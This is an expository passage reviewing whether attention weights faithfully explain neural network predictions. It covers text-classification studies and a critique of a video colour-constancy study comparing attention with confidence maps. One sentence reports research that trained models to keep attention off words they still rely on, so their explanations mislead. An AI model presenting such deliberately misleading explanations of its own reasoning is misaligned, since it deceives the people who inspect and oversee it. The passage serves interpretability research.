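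It follows from the formula that other weights giving nearly the same prediction will almost always exist. A film review in the IMDB data has 179 words on average, each with its own weight. The weights only have to be non-negative, add up to one and keep the score $\sum_t \alpha_t s_t$ about the same. For a confident prediction, even the condition on the score is loose. When the original probability is 0.01, a tolerance of 0.01 allows any probability from 0 to 0.02, and so any score below about −3.9. If most words in a bad review have hidden states with strongly negative scores $s_t$, almost any set of attention weights will keep the total in that range.

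Still, it matters what the heatmap is supposed to explain. Only the original weights correctly record which numbers the network multiplied. But a reader who sees "waste" highlighted normally concludes that the prediction was negative because the network attended to that word. If the weight could have been on "was" with the same result, this conclusion is wrong. Wiegreffe and Pinter largely concede this, writing that it makes sense to demand a single set of weights if one wants to know how the network really gets from input to output, and that the demand fails only for those content with a plausible account. In the terms that Jacovi and Goldberg set out a year later, the first group wants faithfulness and the second plausibility. Jain and Wallace, for their part, would prefer the network to highlight every explanation when several hold at once, but they allow that some people may accept one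 that is merely sufficient.

The other objection is that Jain and Wallace changed the weights separately from the module that computes them, although that module was trained together with the other layers. Their search for alternative weights treats each weight as a free number and optimizes separately for each text, so it never produces a network that would compute those weights. This is a good objection to calling the alternative weights an equally valid explanation. It is weaker against the shuffling test, because a test that intervenes on the weights has to leave everything else unchanged.

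### Equal weights and different random seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter set three conditions of their own for attention to count as a faithful explanation. The network should need attention to perform well, trained networks that make similar predictions should not have widely different attention weights, and the weights should also work in a network that processes each word without its context. They tested these conditions on six of the two-class datasets.

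For the first condition, they trained a second version of each network in which every word had the same weight during both training and testing, so the other layers could adapt to the equal weights. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases that a network finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, and has a maximum of 1. With equal weights, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes data but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. They dropped the two news datasets from the later tests, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

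That remark goes too far, since a network can use something that it could have done without. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) replaces the learned weights in a network already trained with attention. On 20 Newsgroups, the score fell from 90.9 by 9.8 points with equal weights and by 14.1 with shuffled ones. The networks in the two papers aren't identical, but the contrast is large. A network trained with equal weights from the start does almost as well as one with attention, while a network trained with attention does clearly worse once it loses its learned weights. As in the pooling comparison for FC4, training without learned weights shows whether the task needs them, but finding out whether a finished network relies on them requires swapping them in that network. This matters for the later work on video, because Rizzo and colleagues adapt the test of training with equal weights but describe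 it as a swap in a finished network.

The second test provides a baseline for the divergences that Jain and Wallace found. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks in the ordinary way, with the same design and data but different random starting values, and compared their attention weights with those of the original network. On SST the weights hardly varied. For patients without diabetes they varied a great deal, so the large divergences that Jain and Wallace found for these patients are less remarkable than they look. But this variation doesn't settle whether the weights are faithful. The networks may have learned to solve the task differently, in which case each set of weights could be an accurate account of its own network. Or the task may not constrain the weights.

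### Training a whole network to attend elsewhere

To meet their own objection to the free search, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks as adversaries. An adversary has the same design as the original network, and training adjusts all of its parameters. Its loss for each text is

$$L = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the difference between the predictions of the adversary $a$ and the original network $b$. The second term rewards the adversary for attention weights that differ from the original's, and a larger $\lambda$ strengthens this reward. The adversary can't optimize the weights for each text separately, because one set of parameters produces the weights for all texts, including those outside the training data.

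Such networks exist. On IMDB, an adversary with an average divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, had an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. On the diabetes data, an adversary with a divergence of 0.646 had an F1 score of 0.690, compared with 0.775 for the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention is fairly easy to manipulate in most of these tasks, though much less so than the free search suggested. This part of their paper supports Jain and Wallace more than its title implies. It is doubtful, however, that the finding extends beyond two-class problems. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the same training to question answering and sentence pairs, but failed to produce networks with different weights.

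### Borrowed weights in a non-contextual network

Wiegreffe and Pinter's remaining test uses the learned attention weights in a simpler network. They replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word alone, and imposed a fixed set of attention weights on each text. These weights stay the same during training and testing, while the network learns its other parameters. If the weights mark words that carry information about the answer, they should help a network that has no access to context. The table gives the F1 scores, with the two LSTM versions for comparison. The last row uses the weights of adversaries trained with $\lambda = 0.001$.

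| Network | Weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM | equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Non-contextual | equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Non-contextual | learned by itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Non-contextual | from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Non-contextual | from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

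The simpler network did better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself on all four datasets. The gain was only 0.007 on SST but 0.054 on the diabetes data. The LSTM's weights are therefore not arbitrary, because its attention had found words that are informative in their own right.

The adversaries' weights did badly except on the anaemia data, where the adversary had stayed closer to the original. On SST and IMDB they were far worse than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the alternative weights are not equally good explanations. A second reading is less favourable to attention. The IMDB adversary scored 0.905 with these weights, but the non-contextual network scored only 0.700 with them. The adversary must have obtained its answers from hidden states at words that contain little information by themselves, into which the LSTM had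 copied information from elsewhere in the review. An ordinary LSTM can do the same, so a high weight on "waste" need not reflect the word itself.

The test is also limited as a test of faithfulness because it measures how useful the weights are to a second network. Weights could mark informative words perfectly and still have little effect on the first network's output. Wiegreffe and Pinter don't claim to have shown that attention is faithful in general. In AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), they warn against any "one-size-fits-all stance" and recommend testing each combination of task and model.

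### Hidden states that are nearly alike

None of the three papers explains fully why shuffling the weights does so little. Mohankumar and colleagues propose that the hidden states of an LSTM resemble one another. Suppose that new weights $\alpha'_t$ replace the learned ones. Both sets add up to one, so their differences add up to zero, and subtracting the average hidden state $\bar h$ from every term changes nothing:

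$$\sum_t \alpha'_t h_t - \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t (\alpha'_t - \alpha_t)(h_t - \bar h)$$

Changing the attention weights affects the network's output only through the differences between the hidden states. If the hidden states are all close to their average, the network gives nearly the same answer whatever the weights are.

Mohankumar and colleagues measured the resemblance as conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean state $\bar h$. It is 1 when all the hidden states point in the same direction. Even unrelated directions give a value above zero, because each state is part of the mean. In the LSTMs, conicity lay between 0.43 and 0.77 across all the datasets, whereas random directions gave 0.02 to 0.30. The hidden states are much more alike than random directions would be, but not nearly identical, since a cosine of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees.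 For the output to change little, the remaining differences must also have little effect on the last layer, and conicity doesn't measure that effect.

To test the idea, they trained two networks with more varied hidden states. The Orthogonal LSTM removes the part of each new hidden state that points along the average of the earlier ones. The Diversity LSTM is an ordinary LSTM trained with conicity added to the loss, which pushes the hidden states apart.

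| Dataset | Conicity, ordinary LSTM | Conicity, Diversity LSTM | Accuracy, ordinary LSTM (%) | Accuracy, Diversity LSTM (%) | Accuracy, non-contextual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.68 | 0.20 | 81.79 | 79.95 | 80.05 |
| IMDB | 0.69 | 0.08 | 89.49 | 88.54 | 88.29 |
| Yelp | 0.53 | 0.06 | 95.60 | 95.40 | 92.85 |
| bAbI questions, task 1 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 99.10 | 100.00 | 42.00 |
| CNN questions | 0.45 | 0.06 | 63.07 | 58.19 | 37.40 |

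In both new versions, shuffling the attention weights of the trained network now changed the output considerably. Removing hidden states in order of attention, as Serrano and Smith had done, also changed decisions after fewer removals on several datasets. Changing one property of the hidden states, their similarity, made the weights matter, which is good evidence that this similarity is a cause of the failures.

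The heatmaps became more plausible too. On Yelp reviews, the ordinary LSTM gave 28.6% of its attention to punctuation, which makes up 11% of the text, while the Diversity LSTM gave punctuation 3.1%. Fifteen computer science graduates compared heatmaps from the two networks, with three judging each example. They preferred the Diversity LSTM's heatmaps in 72% of the Yelp examples and 99% of the examples from the first bAbI task.

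On SST and IMDB, the Diversity LSTM was about as accurate as the non-contextual network in the last column, so it may have gained a readable heatmap by giving up most of its use of context. A non-contextual network would be the simpler choice for those tasks. On question answering, the Diversity LSTM kept most or all of its accuracy, while the non-contextual network failed. But a network can answer such questions only by combining information from several words, so the Diversity LSTM's hidden states must still be mixed to some extent, however much they differ from one another.

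*Staying True to Your Word* addresses the mixing more directly by adding training objectives that tie each hidden state to its own word. In the version that also learns to fill in masked words, replacing the learned weights with equal ones lowered the score on 20 Newsgroups by 76.3 points, compared with 9.8 in the ordinary network. With learned weights, this version scored 91.5, slightly higher than the ordinary network. Giving an adversary different attention weights also reduced its agreement with the network's predictions more than it did for the ordinary network, on every dataset apart from one outlying result on the diabetes data.

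### Why use attention at all?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, question the purpose of these repairs. Most people in the dispute, they observe, want to know which words mattered most to a prediction, and they want it on behalf of a developer who needs a faithful answer. Other methods exist for exactly this purpose. One of them multiplies the gradient of the output by the word's embedding $x_i$:

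$$\nabla_{x_i} f_c(x_1, \dots, x_n) \cdot x_i$$

Here $f_c$ is the network's score for class $c$. The gradient alone measures how sensitive the score is to a change in the word, and the product estimates how much the actual word contributed to the score. Integrated gradients refines this method by averaging the gradient over many steps between a blank input and the real one, because the gradient can be close to zero when the network is already certain. Occlusion methods blank out one word at a time and record how much the score drops.

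All of these methods follow the computation from the words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes a single step in the middle, before the last layer and at a point where the hidden states may already be mixed. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers judge attention by its agreement with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves. They add that convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. Attention weights can also be made deliberately misleading, as Pruthi and colleagues (2020) showed by training models that keep attention off certain words while still relying on them.

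The best defence of attention is that the dispute has focused on tasks where attention has little effect. Bastings and Filippova themselves cite Vashishth and colleagues (2019), who argued that attention matters far more in tasks that involve two texts, such as translation. Replacing the learned weights with equal ones badly damages a translation network's performance, while random weights barely affect a text classifier. Even in translation, though, Ding and colleagues (2019) found that saliency methods matched words with their translations better than attention did.

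Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that the alternatives also have faults. Occlusion, like other erasure methods, may produce text unlike anything in the training data. Some saliency methods have given unreliable results in other tests. No method that gives one number per word can show that "not" matters only because "good" follows it. For people other than developers, attention may be useful even if it isn't faithful. Strout and colleagues (2019) trained attention to match human annotations and found that this attention helped people finish a task faster than ordinary or random attention did.

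## Nine video networks compared: attention against confidence

Rizzo and colleagues built the confidence map of FC4 and the attention module of Meng and colleagues into networks that estimate the colour of light in video. After training the networks, they replaced the learned weights. They concluded that confidence maps can be faithful explanations in this task and that attention weights are not. Their measurements support a narrower conclusion. Random weights did much more damage in the networks with a spatial confidence map than in those with attention alone, but the standards for passing the test that attention failed were very different for the two designs.

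### Estimating the light from several frames

A phone's camera captures frames to display on the screen before the user takes a photo. Temporal colour constancy is the task of using earlier frames to help estimate the colour of the light in the final frame, called the shot frame. The earlier frames may show surfaces that reveal this colour better than anything in the shot frame.

Qian, Käpylä and colleagues (2020) collected the data for *A Benchmark for Temporal Color Constancy*. They gave university students phones that stored raw frames from the moment the camera app opened, and asked them to take photographs whenever they wished. Between October 2019 and January 2020 the students recorded 600 sequences, indoors and outdoors, of 3 to 17 frames each (7.3 on average). Immediately after each shot, the student put a small cube with grey surfaces into the scene and photographed it, which gave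 the true colour of the light for the shot frame only. The cube never appears in the frames that a network receives, so it doesn't need to be blacked out.

For comparison, the mean angular error on this dataset was 6.45 degrees for Gray-World, which derives the colour of the light from the average of all pixels, and 11.20 degrees for White-Patch, which uses the brightest values. Both are old methods that need no training.

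Rizzo and colleagues' networks follow a design that Qian and colleagues introduced with the dataset. SqueezeNet, the small network that FC4 also uses, computes features for each frame. A convolutional LSTM then reads the frames in order. It stores its memory as a stack of grids instead of the single list of numbers used by an ordinary LSTM, so it can keep track of where in the frame something appeared. A fully connected layer turns the result into a colour.

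Without any saliency weights, this network had a mean error of 2.28 degrees, averaged over four divisions of the data into training and test sequences. In an earlier paper, *Cascading Convolutional Temporal Colour Constancy*, the same group (Rizzo, Conati and colleagues, 2021) reported a lower error, 1.98 degrees over four splits, for the full network of Qian and colleagues after 2,000 passes through the training data. The networks in the 2022 study had 500 passes, which may explain part of the difference.

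### Weights over space and over time

The saliency weights can act at two points in the network. Spatial weights multiply the features at each location in a frame, and temporal weights determine how much each frame contributes.

```
frames → SqueezeNet → features of each frame
       → × spatial weights (one per location)
       → × temporal weights (one per frame)
       → convolutional LSTM → fully connected layer → colour of the light
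```

Spatial attention uses the three-layer mask of Meng and colleagues, with a value between 0 and 1 at every location. Rizzo and colleagues do not mention the penalty terms that kept the original masks smooth and sharply contrasted. Temporal attention gives frame $i$ a score at each step $t$ of the LSTM and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$e_{ti} = \Phi_H(H_{t-1}) + \Phi_X(\tilde X_i), \qquad w_{ti} = \frac{\exp(e_{ti})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{tk})}$$

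Here $\tilde X_i$ is the features of frame $i$ after the spatial mask, $H_{t-1}$ is the LSTM's memory, and $\Phi_H$ and $\Phi_X$ are two small networks. At every step, the LSTM receives a weighted sum of all the frames.

In the formula as written, the term $\Phi_H(H_{t-1})$ is the same for every frame, so it cancels in the division. The weights are therefore identical at every step, and the LSTM always receives the same blend of frames, with no information about their order. Neither paper discusses this effect. The code may differ, for example by applying another function after the addition, as the attention module of Bahdanau and colleagues does.

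Spatial confidence is an extra channel, as in FC4, but here it multiplies features instead of finished colour estimates. The LSTM and the last layer then process these features, so the output can't be split exactly into regional contributions as it can in FC4. The map works much like an attention mask but needs fewer parameters.

A frame's weight, or temporal confidence, is the average of its spatial confidence map rather than the output of a separate channel. Rizzo and colleagues justify this by citing Hu and colleagues, who found a link between average confidence and accuracy. Training can directly reward that link here, unlike in FC4, because a higher average gives a frame more influence on the answer.

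The nine networks use attention, confidence or a mixture of the two, each applied over space, time or both. The mixture uses confidence for the spatial weights and attention for the temporal ones. A mixed network with only spatial weights should therefore be the same as the spatial confidence network, but the paper lists them separately, with errors of 2.45 and 2.64 degrees, and doesn't explain how they differ. If they don't differ, the 0.19-degree gap measures how much results vary between training runs.

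### Random weights in the finished networks

In their first test, Rizzo and colleagues replaced each trained network's learned saliency weights with random numbers from a uniform distribution and left the rest of the network unchanged. A network passed if its error rose by a statistically significant amount. The table gives the mean angular error in degrees, averaged over the four splits.

| Saliency | Applied over | Learned weights | Random weights | Increase |
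|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.28 | – | – |
| Attention | space | 2.32 | 2.74 | 0.42 |
| Attention | time | 2.22 | 2.90 | 0.68 |
| Attention | both | 2.83 | 3.66 | 0.83 |
| Confidence | space | 2.64 | 10.43 | 7.79 |
| Confidence | time | 2.28 | 2.94 | 0.66 |
| Confidence | both | 2.90 | 12.16 | 9.26 |
| Mixed | space | 2.45 | 11.70 | 9.25 |
| Mixed | time | 2.60 | 5.23 | 2.63 |
| Mixed | both | 2.84 | 9.97 | 7.13 |

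All nine networks passed the significance test, so none of them has weights with no effect at all. But a pass doesn't reflect the large differences in the last column. The test compares each increase in error with its spread over the splits, which was tiny for attention and huge for confidence. Dividing the increase by the typical spread gives about 3.9 for spatial attention and 2.5 for spatial confidence, so attention had the stronger result by this measure, even though the confidence network's error rose almost 19 times as much.

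The size of the increase is a better indication of how much the network relies on its weights, but it still understates the effect, since an answer can move from one side of the truth to the other without changing its error. If two answers have errors of $a$ and $b$ degrees, the angle between them is at least the difference between $a$ and $b$ and at most their sum. On average, random weights therefore moved the answers of the spatial attention network by between 0.4 and 5.1 degrees, and those of the spatial confidence network by between 7.8 and 13.1 degrees. These ranges do not overlap, so the confidence network's answers must have moved further on average.

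The two designs behave almost identically with temporal weights. Random weights raised the error from 2.22 to 2.90 degrees with temporal attention and from 2.28 to 2.94 degrees with temporal confidence. The designs differ noticeably only when the weights vary across locations.

The large increases may instead be due to the size of the random numbers. The overall size of the confidences doesn't matter in FC4, but the video networks pass the masked features straight to the LSTM. If the random values are larger or smaller on average than the learned ones, all the features grow or shrink together, and this can disrupt the later layers even if they don't depend on which locations have the high weights. The paper does not report the typical values of either kind of mask, so the random numbers may have been a poorer match in size for the confidence maps. Shuffling the learned values among the locations,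 as Jain and Wallace did with words, would have kept the average and changed only the placement.

Rizzo and colleagues describe their test as an adaptation of Wiegreffe and Pinter's, but Wiegreffe and Pinter trained their networks with equal weights from the start. In the spatial video networks, an equal mask would multiply all features by the same number, which the later layers could learn to undo. Training with such a mask is therefore practically the same as training the network without saliency, which had an error of 2.28 degrees. The three spatial networks did no better, with errors of 2.32, 2.64 and 2.45 degrees. By the original test, learned spatial weights are unnecessary for this task, although the swap shows that the finished networks do use them.

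### Imposing the weights on a simpler network

The second test also comes from Wiegreffe and Pinter, who had imposed the attention weights of an LSTM on a network that processes each word alone. Rizzo and colleagues made a spatial network non-contextual by replacing SqueezeNet with a single linear layer and keeping the LSTM. For a temporal network, they replaced the LSTM and kept SqueezeNet, and for a network with both kinds of weights, they replaced both parts. They then compared the non-contextual network's error when it used its own learned weights with its error when it used weights from a separately trained contextual network.

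To pass, the imposed weights must give a significantly lower error than the non-contextual network's own weights, and they must also give a lower error than the contextual network had with random weights. The fifth column below shows the contextual network's error with random weights.

| Saliency | Applied over | Own weights | Imposed weights | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | space | 9.70 | 4.10 | 2.74 | fails, above the limit |
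| Attention | time | 9.64 | 9.65 | 2.90 | fails, no gain |
| Attention | both | 9.64 | 7.12 | 3.66 | fails, gain not significant |
| Confidence | space | 9.69 | 3.86 | 10.43 | passes |
| Confidence | time | 9.65 | 9.65 | 2.94 | fails, no gain |
| Confidence | both | 9.64 | 5.03 | 12.16 | passes |
| Mixed | space | 9.69 | 3.64 | 11.70 | passes |
| Mixed | time | 9.64 | 9.66 | 5.23 | fails, no gain |
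| Mixed | both | 9.64 | 8.35 | 9.97 | fails, gain not significant |

Rizzo and colleagues point out that all three networks that passed have spatial confidence. They suggest that confidence is closer to the network's decisions because the network learns it together with the other feature maps, and that attention's extra parameters may let a network do without the attention weights. But the mixed network with weights over both space and time also has a spatial confidence map, and it failed. The temporal confidence network, which derives its confidence from the same kind of map, failed as well.

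### What the limit measures

Spatial attention and spatial confidence worked almost equally well when imposed on the simpler network. The error fell from 9.70 to 4.10 degrees with attention and from 9.69 to 3.86 degrees with confidence. The 0.24-degree difference between the final errors is about half the spread over the splits. Both kinds of weights carry useful information from one network to another.

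Attention failed because its limit was 2.74 degrees, while the limit for confidence was 10.43. A network that does worse with random weights gets a higher limit. For the three networks that passed, the limit excluded nothing. Before any weights were imposed, the non-contextual networks had errors of 9.64 to 9.69 degrees, below the limits of 10.43, 11.70 and 12.16. These three could have failed only the comparison with the non-contextual networks' own weights, which spatial attention also passed.

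The next table applies other limits to the three spatial networks.

| Limit on the error with imposed weights | Attention, 4.10 | Confidence, 3.86 | Mixed, 3.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each contextual network with random weights (2.74, 10.43, 11.70) | fails | passes | passes |
| Non-contextual network with its own weights (about 9.7) | passes | passes | passes |
| Contextual attention network with random weights (2.74), applied to all | fails | fails | fails |
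| Contextual network without saliency (2.28) | fails | fails | fails |

The verdicts differ only when each network has its own limit. Wiegreffe and Pinter made their main comparisons within the non-contextual network, between imposed, self-learned and equal weights. They mentioned in passing that imposed weights also beat an LSTM with equal weights, but they did not make this a condition. Since their LSTM had trained with those equal weights, it was reasonably accurate. The nearest counterpart in the video study is the network without saliency, at 2.28 degrees.

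The limit has some merit, because a network whose answers collapse under random weights clearly depends on those weights, and faithfulness requires dependence. But the test with random weights had already measured this dependence directly, so reusing its results as a limit adds no new evidence. Rizzo and colleagues interpret the failure of spatial attention as a sign that the contextual layers matter more for accuracy than the attention weights do. They are probably right, but a heatmap can be faithful even if the weights matter less than the rest of the network. SqueezeNet could contribute most of the accuracy while the mask still correctly showed which locations most influenced the answer.

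### Non-contextual networks that barely learned the task

The errors of the non-contextual networks are suspiciously high and uniform. With the networks' own weights, all nine errors lie between 9.64 and 9.70 degrees, although three different sets of layers had been replaced. Gray-World, which only averages pixels, has an error of 6.45 degrees on the dataset's standard split. The non-contextual networks may be giving nearly the same colour for every video.

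The temporal networks are the strangest case because they kept SqueezeNet and lost only the LSTM. FC4 does far better with the same SqueezeNet and single photographs, though on another dataset. Losing the order of the frames is unlikely to explain an error of 9.64 degrees, so these networks probably did not train properly. Weighting the frames differently cannot help a network that gives almost the same answer whatever the frames contain. The failures of temporal attention and temporal confidence may therefore not be evidence about the weights at all.

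Rizzo and colleagues considered why imposed weights might make no difference. They argue that equal errors are inconclusive if the two sets of weights are nearly the same, and give a task that is too easy as one possible cause. If the weights differ strongly, as they did in all the networks in question, they conclude that the network does not use them. They don't discuss the possibility that a network performs too badly for any weights to help, which would give the same result. They also suggest that temporal weights concentrate on very few frames, so a network learns not to use them to keep the information in the others. This fits poorly with the effect of random weights, which raised the error by about 30% in the temporal attention and temporal confidence networks, compared with 18% for spatial attention.

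The imposed masks did improve the spatial networks, but the cause is uncertain. Replacing SqueezeNet with one linear layer removed SqueezeNet's mixing of locations, along with many layers of processing and everything it had learned from recognising objects. The LSTM still combined neighbouring locations through its 5 × 5 filters, so the network was not strictly non-contextual. The imposed masks came from a network with SqueezeNet intact and could have supplied part of what was missing. They may have marked the informative locations, as a good explanation should. They may also have contained information about the light, for example if a mask takes higher values under yellow light than under blue. A network trained with the masks could learn to infer the colour from them. Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed their weights during both training and testing, whereas Rizzo and colleagues describe only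 a comparison on the test set and don't say which weights were used during training.

With imposed weights, the errors of the networks with weights over both space and time had a standard deviation of almost 3 degrees across the four splits, compared with about 0.5 for the spatial networks. Averages and spreads of this size would result if imposed weights helped greatly on some splits and hardly at all on others. The last column shows sets of four errors that would produce roughly the published figures.

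| Saliency over both | Average error | Standard deviation | Verdict | Possible errors on the four splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 5.03 | 2.89 | passes | 3.6, 3.6, 3.6, 9.4 |
| Attention | 7.12 | 2.81 | fails | 4.7, 4.7, 9.6, 9.6 |
| Mixed | 8.35 | 2.85 | fails | 4.1, 9.8, 9.8, 9.8 |

Other sets of errors would also fit, and the paper gives no results for individual splits. But if this reconstruction is roughly right, the pass for confidence and the two failures reflect how often a network trained successfully, and one or two splits decided each result. Retraining the networks from several random starting points would show whether the order is stable.

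### Contradictions in the published results

The text of the 2022 paper does not match its tables in several places. Rizzo and colleagues write that every network with saliency had a higher error than the baseline, if not significantly so, but in their table temporal attention has an error of 2.22 degrees, below the baseline of 2.28, and temporal confidence equals the baseline. They also write that attention over both space and time differed little from the baseline, but its error in the table is 2.83 degrees, more than half a degree higher. They write that the three most accurate networks all weight frames over time, but the third most accurate network in the table uses spatial attention, with an error of 2.32 degrees.

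If the table's rows for spatial attention and for attention over both had been swapped, that would explain the last two contradictions. The limit for spatial attention would then be 3.66 degrees instead of 2.74. Its error with imposed weights was 4.10 degrees, so it would still fail, but by less.

The tables for the imposed weights also have baseline rows, which the paper does not define. They probably give the error of the non-contextual networks with random or equal weights. Two of the baseline rows for spatial weights are almost certainly misprinted. The one in the attention table gives an average error of 19.44 degrees for the easiest quarter of the videos and 9.23 for the hardest, which is impossible. The confidence row starts with an error of 19.35 degrees, then repeats the averages from the table for the mixed networks, shifted one column to the right. In that table, the spatial baseline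 is a believable 9.83. None of this changes the verdicts, because neither condition uses the baseline rows. If the baseline means random or equal weights, spatial attention would also easily meet Wiegreffe and Pinter's original standard, with an error of 4.10 degrees against about 9.8.

The finding that no network was significantly less accurate than the baseline is also weak, because four splits are enough to detect only large, consistent differences. The network with confidence over both space and time had an error of 2.90 degrees, 27% above the baseline. All three networks that passed both tests had higher errors than the network without saliency, whereas confidence-weighted pooling had reduced the error in FC4.

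### Acknowledged limits and later versions

Rizzo and colleagues say the most important limit of their study is that it used only one task and one dataset. They planned to run the same tests on the text datasets from the earlier dispute, which could have shown whether confidence also does better than attention outside colour correction. They also had no threshold for deciding when two sets of weights differ enough for equal errors to count as a failure. Their measure of the difference between spatial masks would make such a threshold hard to choose. It is the sum of structural similarity, intersection over union and binary cross-entropy. The first two cannot exceed 1, and the reported values were above 125, so nearly all of the total must come from binary cross-entropy.

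The group published the study again as a book chapter, Rizzo, Conati and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Causality in Saliency-Based Explanations of Deep Learning Models*. In the abstract, they put their conclusion in causal terms: attention "does not offer causal faithfulness" and confidence does. They describe the same task and the same two adapted tests there, so the chapter restates the earlier study and is not an independent replication. ScienceGate, a publication index, lists one work that cites the chapter.

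Rizzo returns to the nine networks in his 2026 doctoral thesis, *Reconciling Theory and Practice in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, and distinguishes the two designs in another way. He describes attention weights as comparative, because they divide emphasis among parts of the input, and confidence weights as scaling each part separately. This is accurate for temporal attention, whose weights add up to one, but not for the spatial attention in these networks, whose mask values need not. In the spatial networks, where attention and confidence gave such different results, both kinds of weights simply scale the features.

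The thesis also sets a stricter standard for a causal explanation. Altering the parts with high weights must change the output correspondingly, and altering the parts with low weights must not. The two 2022 tests replaced all the spatial or temporal weights at once, so they can show that a network needs its confidence map, but not that the brightest places on the heatmap influenced the answer more than the darkest ones.

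## Can a larger network ignore its own saliency?

Rizzo and colleagues suggest that attention may have failed their second test because the attention networks were too large, with about three times as many trainable parameters as the confidence networks. They write that attention networks might "get sufficiently complex to achieve high accuracy while ignoring saliency". They also mention a possible ceiling effect, in which parameters beyond those needed for the task cannot improve accuracy and so may go unused. From this they infer a possible trade-off between complexity and faithfulness. They present these ideas as conjecture and ran no experiment to test them.

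Written out, the argument has four steps.

1. The attention networks have more parameters than the confidence networks.
2. The extra parameters allow them to solve the task without their saliency weights.
3. A network that can solve the task without its saliency weights will learn to ignore them.
4. A heatmap of ignored weights does not explain the network's decisions.

The last step follows from the definition of faithfulness, and the first is a matter of counting. The two in between are doubtful.

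### Where the extra parameters are

A spatial attention module affects the output only through its mask, which has one number per location. If the later layers ignored the mask, the module's parameters would not affect the prediction, so they can't help the network solve the task without the mask. SqueezeNet, the LSTM and the final layer can already do that, since the network with no saliency was about as accurate as any of the nine. A confidence network has these layers too and could also ignore its map, yet random weights damaged it far more than they damaged the spatial attention networks.

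The paper doesn't break down the threefold difference by layer. The argument is stronger if some of the surplus is in the layers after the mask. A large module could also affect the other layers during training, because the corrections to SqueezeNet pass back through it.

Other results in the same study fit the argument poorly. Temporal attention computes its weights with two small networks, while temporal confidence only averages a map. Random weights raised the error of both by nearly the same amount. They also raised the error of the mixed network with weights over both space and time by about 7 degrees, even though that network includes the temporal attention module.

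Extra parameters could also make the heatmap arbitrary, even though the later layers still respond to it. A confidence channel comes from a single layer, so its value at a location is a simple function of its input features. Three layers of filters can produce a much wider range of masks. If many masks allow the same accuracy, a large module can produce more of them, and the one it learns may have little to do with where the evidence is.

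### How the later layers could ignore a mask

In the video networks, SqueezeNet's features reach the LSTM only after the mask has multiplied them, so no information can bypass the mask. The later layers could still be insensitive to it, because the mask multiplies all the channels at a location by the same number, which leaves the ratios between them unchanged. Layers that judged the colour of the light mainly from these ratios would be little affected, except where the mask's values were close to zero.

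Random attention weights raised the error of every attention network, though by only 18% in the spatial one. This counts against the claim that attention networks ignore these weights entirely, but the networks may still depend on them only a little.

However, the result doesn't prove that the learned masks contain useful information. Suppose a module has learned to output 0.5 everywhere. Its heatmap would be blank, and the later layers would have been trained only on evenly scaled features. Replacing its mask with random values would add noise that was absent from training, so the error would rise even though the original mask contained no useful information. An experimenter could detect this by replacing each mask with the network's average mask. The error would stay the same if the masks never varied, and rise if their variation mattered.

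A mask of this kind might also explain why random weights did so little damage to the attention networks. Spatial attention ends in a sigmoid, which gives 0.5 for a score of zero, and uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 also average 0.5. The paper doesn't report whether the learned masks stayed near 0.5, but if they did, replacing them with random ones would have barely changed the overall strength of the features.

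### Weights that matter but mislead

A network can also depend heavily on its weights even when the heatmap ranks the locations in the wrong order. For example, two networks might each add up the weighted features of two locations.

| | Weights | Features | Products | Output | Output with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 and 1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Network B | 0.1 and 0.9 | 9 and 1/9 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | about 4.6 |

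The products are identical, so both networks give the same output, but their heatmaps are opposites. In network B, larger features compensate for the smaller weight. The same is possible with any positive weights. If $a_i$ are the original weights and $a'_i$ the new ones, the features only have to change to

$$h'_i = \frac{a_i}{a'_i}\,h_i$$

This compensation makes network B depend on its weights rather than ignore them. Equal weights leave network A's output at 1 but raise network B's to about 4.6. A test that replaces the weights would therefore detect the dependence, even though network B's heatmap gives the lower weight to the location that contributes nine times as much as the other. A large increase in error under random weights, such as the one in the spatial confidence networks, therefore cannot rule out a heatmap that misleads in this way.

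A trained network would have to compensate in this way on every input, which isn't difficult if the weights depend on what is in the image. For example, the filters could respond nine times as strongly to faces while the saliency weights give faces a ninth of the weight. Even a single confidence filter could learn to do this, so compensation doesn't require surplus parameters.

FC4 blocks compensation in its final step, because Hu and colleagues scale every local colour estimate to length one before the confidence multiplies it.

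Scaling the features to unit length is not enough to prevent compensation when more layers follow. Suppose the two locations have the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the weights are 0.1 and 0.9. The weighted sum is (0.1, 0.9). If the next layer multiplies the first number by 9 and the second by 1/9, the locations contribute 0.9 and 0.1 to the output, and the heatmap again shows them in reverse order of contribution. The video networks have a convolutional LSTM and a fully connected layer after the mask. Rizzo and colleagues also describe no step that scales the features to unit length. Their spatial confidence maps therefore lack the protection that FC4's design provides, and compensation could affect them as easily as it could affect the attention masks.

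### Networks with fixed attention

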